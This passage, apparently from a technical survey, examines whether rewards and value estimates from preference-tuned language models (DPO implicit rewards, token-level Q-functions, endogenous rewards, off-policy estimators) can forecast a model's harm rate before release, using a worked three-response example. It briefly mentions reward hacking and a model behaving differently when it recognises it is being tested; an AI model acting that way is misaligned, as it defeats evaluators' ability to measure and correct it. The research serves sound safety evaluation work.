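# Predicting how a language model will behave from value estimates learned on preference data

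## What is being predicted, and from what data

A large language model assigns a probability to each piece of text that could follow a prompt, and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Developers commonly finish such a model by tuning it on human preferences. People compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they chose. Before releasing the tuned model, a developer can use its probabilities to compute a reward, which is a score for each response, and a value, which forecasts how much reward will follow from any point in a text. It is harder to know whether rewards and values can also be used to predict how often the model will behave harmfully once people use it. Research in reinforcement learning, statistics and AI safety bears on this question.

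### Policies, preferences and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as a simple example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off, and one possible policy turns the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, $x$, and the action is the response, $y$, so the policy is the set of probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$. In the usual set-up, one prompt and one response make a complete episode, because the response does not determine the next prompt.

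Preference data are stored prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which one a judge preferred. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training recipe many later developers followed, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and collected rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Most of those responses came from earlier versions of the model that had learned only from human-written demonstrations. The behavior policy, meaning the policy that produced the data, was therefore different from the tuned policy. The rankings also reflect the tastes of a particular group, and Ouyang and colleagues state that their method aligns the model with their own labelers and researchers rather than with human values in general. In most of the popular preference datasets for the direct tuning methods described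 below, according to Lambert, the judge is a strong language model rather than a person.

To get from comparisons to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

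Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change any prediction. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, or whether a good response to one prompt is better than a good response to another.

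### Two ways to tune a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting an explicit reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, and training adjusts it until the preferred response in each stored pair tends to score higher. The language model then writes fresh responses to a set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left alone, this process can push the model toward odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, the model from which tuning starts. The quantity to maximize is

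$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where the KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and is zero only when they are equal. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same objective and showed that the policy which maximizes it determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The reward of a response can then be written as $\beta$ times the log of its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model. This is the implicit reward. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of $r$ gives a loss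 that depends only on the two models' probabilities for the stored responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred, $y_l$ is the response it rejected, and the average is over the stored pairs. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, with the largest changes on pairs where $y_l$ currently has the higher implicit reward. DPO takes little compute because the model generates no text during training. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

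### A prompt with three responses

Suppose a prompt asks for help with something dangerous and a model can respond in only three ways. Response A is a safe refusal, B is a harmful answer, and C is the same harmful answer in different words. A judge compared A with B and preferred A, but no judge saw C. That comparison is the only stored data for this prompt.

| Response | Probability before tuning (reference model) | Probability after tuning |
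|---|---|---|
| A: safe refusal | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B: harmful answer | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| C: same harmful answer, reworded | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Any harmful answer (B or C) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Tuning has almost eliminated B, the answer the judge rejected. But 0.19 of the 0.29 probability that B lost went to C, so the model still gives a harmful answer 40% of the time, down from 50%.

The DPO loss is nevertheless very low. Before tuning, both log-ratios are zero, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers A to B is one half and the loss is 0.69. Tuning multiplies the probability of A by 1.2 and divides that of B by 30. With $\beta$ set to 1, the predicted probability that a judge prefers A to B is now 36/37, or 97%, and the loss is 0.03. This calculation doesn't use the probability of C, so a different tuned model, with probabilities of about 0.984 for A, 0.016 for B and almost zero for C, would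 have the same loss to within rounding but a harm rate of under 2%.

The numbers are invented, but researchers worry about this mechanism in practice. DPO is designed to widen the gap between the two stored responses, and Lambert reports that it often does so by lowering the probability of both, the rejected one by more. Some researchers have proposed that the lost probability goes to responses outside the data, an effect known as preference displacement, though Lambert adds that its practical impact is not well understood. The example is a mild case, since A gains probability too.

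### Values and Q-functions

A reward scores what has happened. A value function looks ahead: it gives the total future reward to expect from a given point onward if a stated policy does the choosing. A Q-function does the same for the point just after a particular action. In symbols, with $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and no discount for later rewards,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

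If the whole response counts as one action, no actions follow it, so the Q-function equals the reward. The value of a prompt is then the average reward of the policy's responses to it. If a safe response has a reward of 1 and a harmful one has a reward of 0, the example prompt has a value of 0.50 under the reference model and 0.60 under the tuned model.

Language models, however, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action, so every point in a response has a value. If B and C both open with "Sure" and A does not, the value after "Sure" is 0, several sentences before any harmful content appears. The superscript $\pi$ marks the policy that the value depends on, and changing the policy can change the value of the same half-finished sentence.

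### The harm rate

The quantity to predict is the rate at which a candidate model, meaning one that a developer may release, gives harmful responses to the prompts it will meet in use. Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let $D$ be the distribution of prompts that users will send. The harm rate is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]$$

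The rate for the example prompt is 0.40. Real rates are usually far lower. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) define the same kind of target separately for each of 20 categories of misbehavior in OpenAI's models. One behavior they discuss at length occurred about 35 times per 100,000 in real use. They also keep the realized rate separate from any estimate made before release, so that anyone can check the forecast afterwards.

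Someone still has to decide what counts as harmful under this definition. It also counts a mildly rude reply and a working recipe for a poison as one harmful response each, unless the evaluator splits them into categories. Even so, the quantity it defines is more exact than several others that can be mistaken for it.

Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is the share of unseen comparisons in which a model's scores rank the judge's choice higher. On a new comparison of A with B, the tuned model in the example has an accuracy of 100%, even though its harm rate is 40%. Accuracy weights each pair by how often it occurs in the dataset, whereas the harm rate weights each response by how often the candidate gives it.

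Average reward comes closer because it weights responses in this way. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, define a model's value as the average rating that a trusted rater would give its responses. If the rating were 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, this average would be the harm rate (an inference from their definition). Ratings and preferences usually measure something broader than harm. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, define a model's value as the probability that the response it ranks first is also the one a person likes best, and a person may like a harmful response best. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. They expect the answer that complies to be preferred for helpfulness and the refusal to be preferred for harmlessness. They therefore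 had annotators check every response against 14 categories of harm, separately from any ranking. A reward fitted only to comparisons also has no fixed zero, so its average does not correspond to any particular number of harmful responses.

The value of the best possible policy is the easiest of these to mistake for the target, because the literature on language models as value functions is largely about it. The Q-function $Q^*$ in the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues gives the total future reward if an optimal policy writes the rest of the response. With the 1-or-0 reward and no penalty for drift, the best policy for the example prompt always refuses, so its value is 1. The candidate, which is the policy users will interact with, has a value of 0.60.

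### Why predict from stored data

A developer can measure a model's harm rate directly by releasing the model and counting the harms, but this exposes users to the harms the developer wants to prevent. Xiang and colleagues describe online evaluation as often costly, risky and hard to do safely. They also say that reliable human labels are scarce and that existing labels tend to describe models older than the one awaiting release. Bhargava and colleagues also start from the problem of cost. They note that developers collect new human feedback after each round of tuning, and they ask whether feedback on one model's responses could be used to evaluate another model.

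In ordinary safety tests before release, evaluators tend to pick prompts that are difficult or likely to provoke a failure. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but Williams and colleagues point out that the failure rate on such prompts is a poor guide to how often the model will fail in ordinary use. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

Published work suggests four ways to make the prediction. In the papers introduced so far, only Williams and colleagues try to forecast how often a model will misbehave in use, so we are inferring from the other papers' results that their approaches could also be applied to that task.

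- Read the values off the tuned model, on the ground that its probabilities already contain them.
- Reuse logged human judgments of another model's responses, with a statistical correction for the difference between that model and the candidate.
- Distrust any value wherever the data are thin, and lower the estimate there, as researchers do in offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed dataset with no new interaction).
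- Run the candidate itself on realistic prompts, such as stored conversations with an earlier model, and count the harmful responses.

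## The view that a tuned model contains its own value function

Reading values off the tuned model needs the fewest resources of the four approaches. A developer who has the tuned model and its reference model can compute a reward for any response by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to it, without a judge or new data. If the same probabilities also give a value at every point in a text, as Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024, the developer can track how the expected reward changes over the course of a response. The mathematics is sound, but its usefulness for predicting safety depends on which reward the model is optimal for and how much of that reward the probabilities determine.

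### The reward behind a policy

It is simplest to begin with a whole response as one action. For any reward $r$, the policy that does best on the tuning objective, with its penalty for drift, is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to 1. Taking logs and rearranging gives

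$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. (The text of the 2024 paper misprints the second term.) Computing the second term directly would require summing over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between two of them. Rafailov and colleagues proved in 2023 that the log-ratio form loses no generality: under mild assumptions, for any reward in the Bradley-Terry model, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt.

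With $\beta = 0.1$, the prompt with three responses has these implicit rewards:

| Response | Before tuning | After tuning | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe refusal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| B: harmful answer | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.340 |
| C: same harmful answer, reworded | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.067 |

The refusal scores higher than B, which matches the judge's decision. C scores highest because tuning almost doubled its probability, even though it is harmful and no judge saw it. A different $\beta$ would scale all three scores by the same factor without changing their order.

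### One token at a time

The usual reinforcement learning software for RLHF works token by token, but the 2023 derivation of DPO treats the whole response as a single choice. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO again at the token level, with the text so far as the state, $s_t$, and the next token as the action, $a_t$. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The process stops at an end-of-response token, after which there is no more reward. When a judge compares two responses, the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the sums of their token rewards.

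An ordinary optimal policy always picks the action with the highest Q-value. The penalty for drift changes this, and the best policy becomes a "soft" one that prefers tokens with higher Q-values but leaves some probability on the others:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

The value $V^*$ is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values, and it approaches the true maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. A language model already has this form, because it computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, then exponentiates and normalizes the logits to get probabilities. The logits can therefore serve as Q-values.

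A Bellman equation ties the Q-value at one step to the value at the next. With the drift penalty included, it is

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

with $V^* = 0$ once the response has ended. The middle term makes a token costly if the reference model would rarely have written it.

The equation gives a one-to-one link between rewards and Q-functions. Given the rewards, one can start at the last token, where the next value is zero, and work backward to every Q-value. This works because text forms a tree, in which adding tokens never leads back to an earlier state. Given the Q-values, one can solve the same equation for the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. This includes badly tuned models, and they note that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved."

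To get from tokens to a whole response, put the Bellman equation into the log of the policy:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Now add this up over all $T$ tokens. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first survives:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

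This is the earlier formula for a whole response, and $V^*(s_0)$ is $\beta \log Z(x)$ under another name.

A partial sum is also informative. When all the reward comes at the end, the log-ratios of the tokens so far add up to the change in value since the prompt. Suppose again that B and C both open with "Sure" and A does not. That word had a probability of 0.50 before tuning and has 0.40 after it, so the implied value drops by 0.022 as soon as the model writes it. The rest of B lowers the value by another 0.318, while the rest of C raises it by 0.089. The most attractive feature of the approach is that a developer could compute a running forecast like this for any unfinished response with very little computation.

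Two experiments in the 2024 paper suggest that such token scores are informative. Both use Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, tuned on people's comparisons of Reddit post summaries. In one, the researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from \$38,000 to \$250,000 and made the entry-level job a management position. The altered words stood out in the token scores, while the scores elsewhere stayed about the same, although the judges had only compared whole summaries. This is one of a handful of examples, which the paper treats as qualitative evidence.

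The other experiment used beam search, which keeps several promising partial responses at once. By the telescoping sum, the most probable response under an optimal policy is also the one with the highest reward after the drift penalty. On 256 test posts with GPT-4 as the judge, a search with five beams improved the win rate by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of over-optimization, in which the search finds responses that have a high implied reward but are worse.

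### Rewards without preference data

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, took the idea further and dropped the preference data. Their starting point is offline inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain a fixed set of demonstrations. One standard version searches for the Q-function whose soft policy makes the demonstrations most probable. Ordinary language-model training makes its text as probable as possible too, so the trained logits already solve the problem. Running the Bellman equation in reverse then gives what they call an endogenous reward. For a complete response $y$ it equals

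$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the trained model and $\alpha$ is a temperature. There is no reference model here, so the reward is simply the log-probability of the response plus a term for the prompt. A response scores highly when text like it was common in training.

The endogenous reward did well on RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the source, it averaged 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four explicitly trained reward models and 64.6% for the best other method that needed no training. On the safety questions it scored 91.2%, behind the best trained model's 95.7%. On the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard, it scored 49.4%, about what guessing would give.

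The score also depends on the instructions placed before the prompt. Li and colleagues gave the same model different instructions for four fields and tested each version on comparisons from all four. On the academic comparisons, accuracy was 77% with the academic instructions and 30% with the entertainment instructions. They present this as flexibility, which it is for someone building a reward model. But it also means that a model has many endogenous rewards, so a developer forecasting its behavior would have to know which instructions it will have when people use it.

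The main guarantee assumes that the people who produced the training text were acting optimally for some true reward. The preferences implied by the endogenous reward then differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in log-probability on any token in any context. Since the difference can never exceed 1, the bound for a 500-token response with $\alpha = 1$ is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.004. The assumption is also demanding, because much internet text comes from people who were not trying to be safe or helpful.

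Li and colleagues write that nobody can recover the true reward, even with full knowledge of the expert's policy. They also warn of self-reinforcing bias, in which a model might reward itself for outputs that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful. Reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Li and colleagues also show that extracting a new reward from the improved policy and training again would change nothing, because that policy is by construction already optimal for the first reward.

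Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, use the term "mimetic bias" for the underlying problem, which is that the endogenous reward measures how likely the model is to produce a line of reasoning, regardless of its logic. To correct this, they sample several solutions, keep the ones that pass a check on the outcome, and penalize the model for departing from what these solutions have in common. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5–14.2% better than that of the usual endogenous rewards, a gain that came from adding a check that the probabilities did not supply.

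### What the probabilities leave undetermined

The largest gap is the constant for each prompt, which the derivation shows is the value of the prompt, $V^*(s_0)$. It is easy to overlook because it cancels in every comparison, but a developer needs it to know how well the model will do on a given request. Treating the implicit reward as the whole reward amounts to setting $Z(x)$ to 1, which gives every prompt a soft value of zero, whether the user wants a cake recipe or a poison. The formula for the endogenous reward does compute a number for $V(x)$ from the logits at the end of the prompt, but the model's probabilities cannot determine that number, because adding 5 to all of those logits would raise it by 5 and leave every probability the same.

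A second ambiguity arises within each response. One can take any function of the text so far and add its change at each step to the reward for that step. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping, and have known since 1999 that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also leaves the preferences between responses unchanged. In the example, the drop of 0.022 at "Sure" could be a fall in expected future reward, or an immediate penalty of 0.022 with no change in expected future reward. The model's probabilities are the same either way, so they don't determine a running forecast, though they do determine total scores for whole responses, apart from the constant.

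The third difficulty is that $V^*$ and $Q^*$ describe an optimal policy. The tuned model is optimal for its own implied reward, by definition, but it may be far from optimal for the reward a developer has in mind. Suppose safe responses earn 1, harmful ones earn 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy for the example prompt would then give a harmful answer about 5 times in 100,000, while the tuned model gives one 40% of the time. Assuming that tuning had found the optimum for this reward would underestimate the rate of harmful answers by a factor of almost 9,000.

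A language model's parameters can hold values for a policy that nobody would deploy. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model to represent the Q-function of a policy that picks every token uniformly at random. On a mathematics problem, this Q-value is the chance of reaching a correct answer if all the remaining tokens are chosen at random. The chance is tiny, but it is zero only when no continuation can succeed, so always choosing the token with the highest value leads to a correct answer whenever one exists. For the prompt with three responses, choosing one at random has a value of 0.33 under the 1-or-0 reward. That is correct for the random policy, but users will be using the tuned model, whose value is 0.60.

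Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, come closest to reading off the value that a forecast needs. VIMPO is a method for training models on problems with checkable answers. It uses the ordinary expected reward in place of the soft value, and the step from one value to the next becomes

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) - r(s_t,a_t)$$

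This gives every later value once the first is known, but the first must be estimated separately. Kang and colleagues have the model write several responses to the prompt, score them, and use their average score as the starting value. Training then pushes the implied value toward zero at the end of each response, where no reward remains.

The same calculation on the example shows why the training is necessary. Treating each response as one action and starting from the correct value of 0.60 gives implied Q-values of 0.585 for the refusal, 0.226 for B and 0.633 for C, whereas the true Q-values are 1, 0 and 0. The implied Q-values do average 0.60 under the tuned model, but only because the log-ratio minus the KL term always averages to zero. The average therefore just reproduces the starting value, which came from the sampled responses.

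The implied value does help as a training signal. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with VIMPO averaged 39.5%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO, a common method that gives every token in a response the same credit. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training rewards, the gap widened from 2.1 to 3.7 points, with VIMPO at 35.9% and GRPO at 32.2%. These results come from single runs on one kind of task, and nobody has yet tested the implied values as forecasts of harm.

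### Scoring a model on its own responses

A developer might hope to get around these problems by averaging. The procedure would be to sample many responses from the tuned model, score each with the model's implicit reward, and report the mean. But that mean is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

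which is the definition of the KL divergence, multiplied by $\beta$. It can never be negative, and it is zero only if tuning changed nothing. In the example it comes to $0.60 \times 0.018 - 0.01 \times 0.340 + 0.39 \times 0.067$, or about 0.034. This number measures how far the model has moved from the reference and is silent on whether the move was an improvement. Endogenous rewards have a similar defect. The average log-probability of a model's own responses is minus its entropy, so it rewards a model for being predictable.

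The average implicit reward on the reference model's samples is equally uninformative. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it equals $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which can never be positive and is −0.080 in the example. They use this to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less probable. Developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses are typical of it. Their average implicit reward then has to fall as the tuned model moves away from the reference model.

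Scoring the candidate with a different model's implied reward avoids the identity. If $\pi'$ is the second model, tuned from the same reference, the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$$

This is positive when the candidate is closer to the second model than to the reference, and negative when it is further away. Suppose the second model gives probabilities of 0.90 to the refusal and 0.05 to each harmful answer. Four possible candidates would then score as follows:

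| Candidate | Harm rate | Scored by itself | Scored by the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0% | 0.069 | 0.059 |
| The tuned model | 40% | 0.034 | −0.021 |
| The reference model | 50% | 0 | −0.052 |
| Always gives C | 100% | 0.161 | −0.139 |

The model that always gives the harmful answer C gets by far the highest score from its own value function, because C was initially rare and always giving it is the largest change. The second model ranks all four correctly. The unknown constants don't affect the comparison here, since they are the same for every candidate on the same prompts.

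This works because the invented second model is quite safe. If it had learned from the same single comparison as the tuned model, it could have favored C too. The scores are still not harm rates, and the developer now has to generate responses from the candidate, so the method saves less work. Still, separating the writer from the scorer has some practical support. Rafailov and colleagues mention an earlier system in which one model writes several solutions and a second, tuned with DPO, ranks them. They suggest the separation helps prevent reward hacking, where responses exploit flaws in the reward.

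### Recovering the objective from outside

Some researchers treat the tuned model as an expert whose goals are unknown and infer its reward from what it writes. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) reduced the toxicity of two small Pythia models by reinforcement learning against a toxicity classifier. They then set the classifier aside and tried to recover its reward. They paired non-toxic text from the tuned model with toxic text from the original model, and fitted a linear scoring layer that gave the non-toxic text the higher score. On 500 held-out comments, the recovered reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Training the smaller model on the recovered reward reduced its toxicity probability on a set of test prompts from 12.4% to 6.2%, while training it on the original classifier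 reduced it to 6.7%.

Non-identifiability showed up directly in these experiments. The researchers kept the reward from each of 60 passes through the data and found eight that classified about equally well but gave very different scores. Some penalized toxic text heavily, while others mostly gave high scores to clean text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. That is reasonable for training, but a forecast of average reward would change with the choice, and the model's behavior does not determine which choice is right.

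In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) deal with the ambiguity by estimating a distribution over rewards. They pair each response from a tuned model with one from the untuned model and fit a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry formula. They do this in five rounds, starting each later round from the previous round's distribution. A wide distribution means many rewards still fit the data. On toxicity, the final reward scored the tuned model's response higher 75% of the time for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both.

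This method is closer to reading off probabilities than it looks. If the reward could take any form for each prompt, the best fit to such pairs would be $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, up to scale and a constant, which is the implicit reward again. An unrestricted audit of the example would therefore also rank C highest. Restricting the reward to a linear function of the text's features could help. If B and C had the same features, they would get the same score. Because the combined probability of the harmful answers fell from 0.50 to 0.40, that score would be −0.022, below the refusal's 0.018. This is an inference from the formulas, and it depends on the features staying the same when text is reworded, which needs separate evidence.

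The audit's most useful result may be its uncertainty estimate, the spread of the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and tested which signals could identify the affected responses. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a toxicity classifier scored between 0.55 and 0.58, while the spread scored between 0.86 and 0.88. The spread also rose with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Part of that correlation is built into the method, because the variance of a linear reward grows with the size of the features it multiplies. The tests were also limited, using continuations of about 20 tokens and an automatic classifier instead of human judgment.

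Finally, the researchers trained the original model on the rewards they had inferred. Training on rewards from the second round onward reduced toxicity about as well as training on the true classifier. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which the model learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And" that contain no toxic words and no answer. Accuracy on pairs also rose over the five rounds, but it is a weak guide to how precisely the data determine the reward. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 76.0% after one round of fitting and 75.2% after five, although the distribution was far narrower after five.

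## The view that logged human judgments can be reused to evaluate a new model

The implicit reward has no outside check because it comes from the same probabilities it is supposed to assess. Off-policy evaluation starts from people's judgments of actual responses and uses the models' probabilities, if at all, only to weight those judgments. If the new model would give many of the same responses as the old one but in different proportions, a developer who knows both sets of proportions can reweight the old judgments to evaluate the new model. The basic formula comes from a 1952 method for correcting surveys that oversample some groups.

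### Three estimators

Suppose a log contains $n$ prompts, each with a response $y_i$ from the behavior policy $\pi_0$ and a human label $h_i$, which is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Most published work estimates ratings or preferences, so applying its methods to harm labels is an extrapolation, but the algebra is the same for any label.

The direct method fits a predictor $\hat g$ to the logged labels. The candidate then writes $N$ responses of its own, $\tilde y_j$, and the estimate is the average prediction for them:

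$$\hat H_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde x_j, \tilde y_j)$$

This doesn't require either model's probabilities, but the predictor has to be accurate on the candidate's responses, which may be unlike the ones it learned from.

Inverse propensity weighting, also called importance sampling, does without a predictor. It multiplies each logged label by the candidate's probability for that response divided by the behavior policy's:

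$$\hat H_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

If the candidate is twice as likely as the behavior policy to give a response, that response counts twice. Both probabilities must be correct, and the behavior policy must have had some chance of producing every response the candidate might give.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the direct estimate and uses the weighted log to correct the predictor's errors:

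$$\hat H_{\mathrm{DR}} = \hat H_{\mathrm{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(h_i - \hat g(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

The estimate is right on average if either the predictor or the weights are right. If the predictor is right, the differences $h_i - \hat g$ average to zero whatever the weights are, which leaves the direct estimate. If the weights are right, the weighted predictions in the log have the same average as the predictions for the candidate's responses, so they cancel, leaving the weighted labels.

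To see this with the earlier example, suppose people labeled many of the reference model's responses, this time including C, and the predictor is unsure about C:

| Response | Share of the log | Candidate's probability | Weight | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe refusal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B: harmful answer | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| C: same harmful answer, reworded | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.95 | 1 | 0.5 |

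The plain average of the logged labels is 0.50, which is the reference model's harm rate. The direct method gives 0.205 because it treats half of the C responses as harmless. Weighting gives the correct rate of 0.40. The doubly robust estimator adds a correction of $0.20 \times 1.95 \times 0.5 = 0.195$ to the direct estimate, which also gives 0.40.

Setting every weight to 1 gives another well-known method, prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of machine predictions, in fields such as astronomy and genomics. The resulting confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the predictor, and they narrow as its predictions improve. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) adds a parameter that automatically reduces the influence of poor predictions,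 to zero if necessary.

These guarantees require the labeled and unlabeled responses to come from the same distribution. In the example they do not, and prediction-powered inference gives 0.305. The predictor's mistake about C affects 20% of the log but 39% of the candidate's responses, so an unweighted correction is too small. Xiang and colleagues proved that the bias is always the difference between the predictor's average error on the log and its average error on the candidate's responses. A developer can remove the bias by having people label a random sample of the candidate's own responses, but this requires new labels instead of reusing the logged ones.

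### Ranked lists

Preference data record only which response a person liked best, not a label for each response. Bhargava and colleagues adapted the three estimators to such data in an early formulation for language models. In their set-up, a model draws a ranked list of $K$ responses from $L$ possible ones, and a person reorders the list. The model earns a reward of 1 if the person leaves its top response first.

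Weighting by the probability of the whole list wastes information. The reference model in the example produces the list A, B, C with probability 0.30 and the tuned model produces it with probability 0.015, for a weight of 0.05. The list A, C, B has a weight of 2.9. But the person sees the same three responses either way, and Bhargava and colleagues assume that the order on the screen does not affect which one the person likes best. Their set-based estimator therefore ignores the order:

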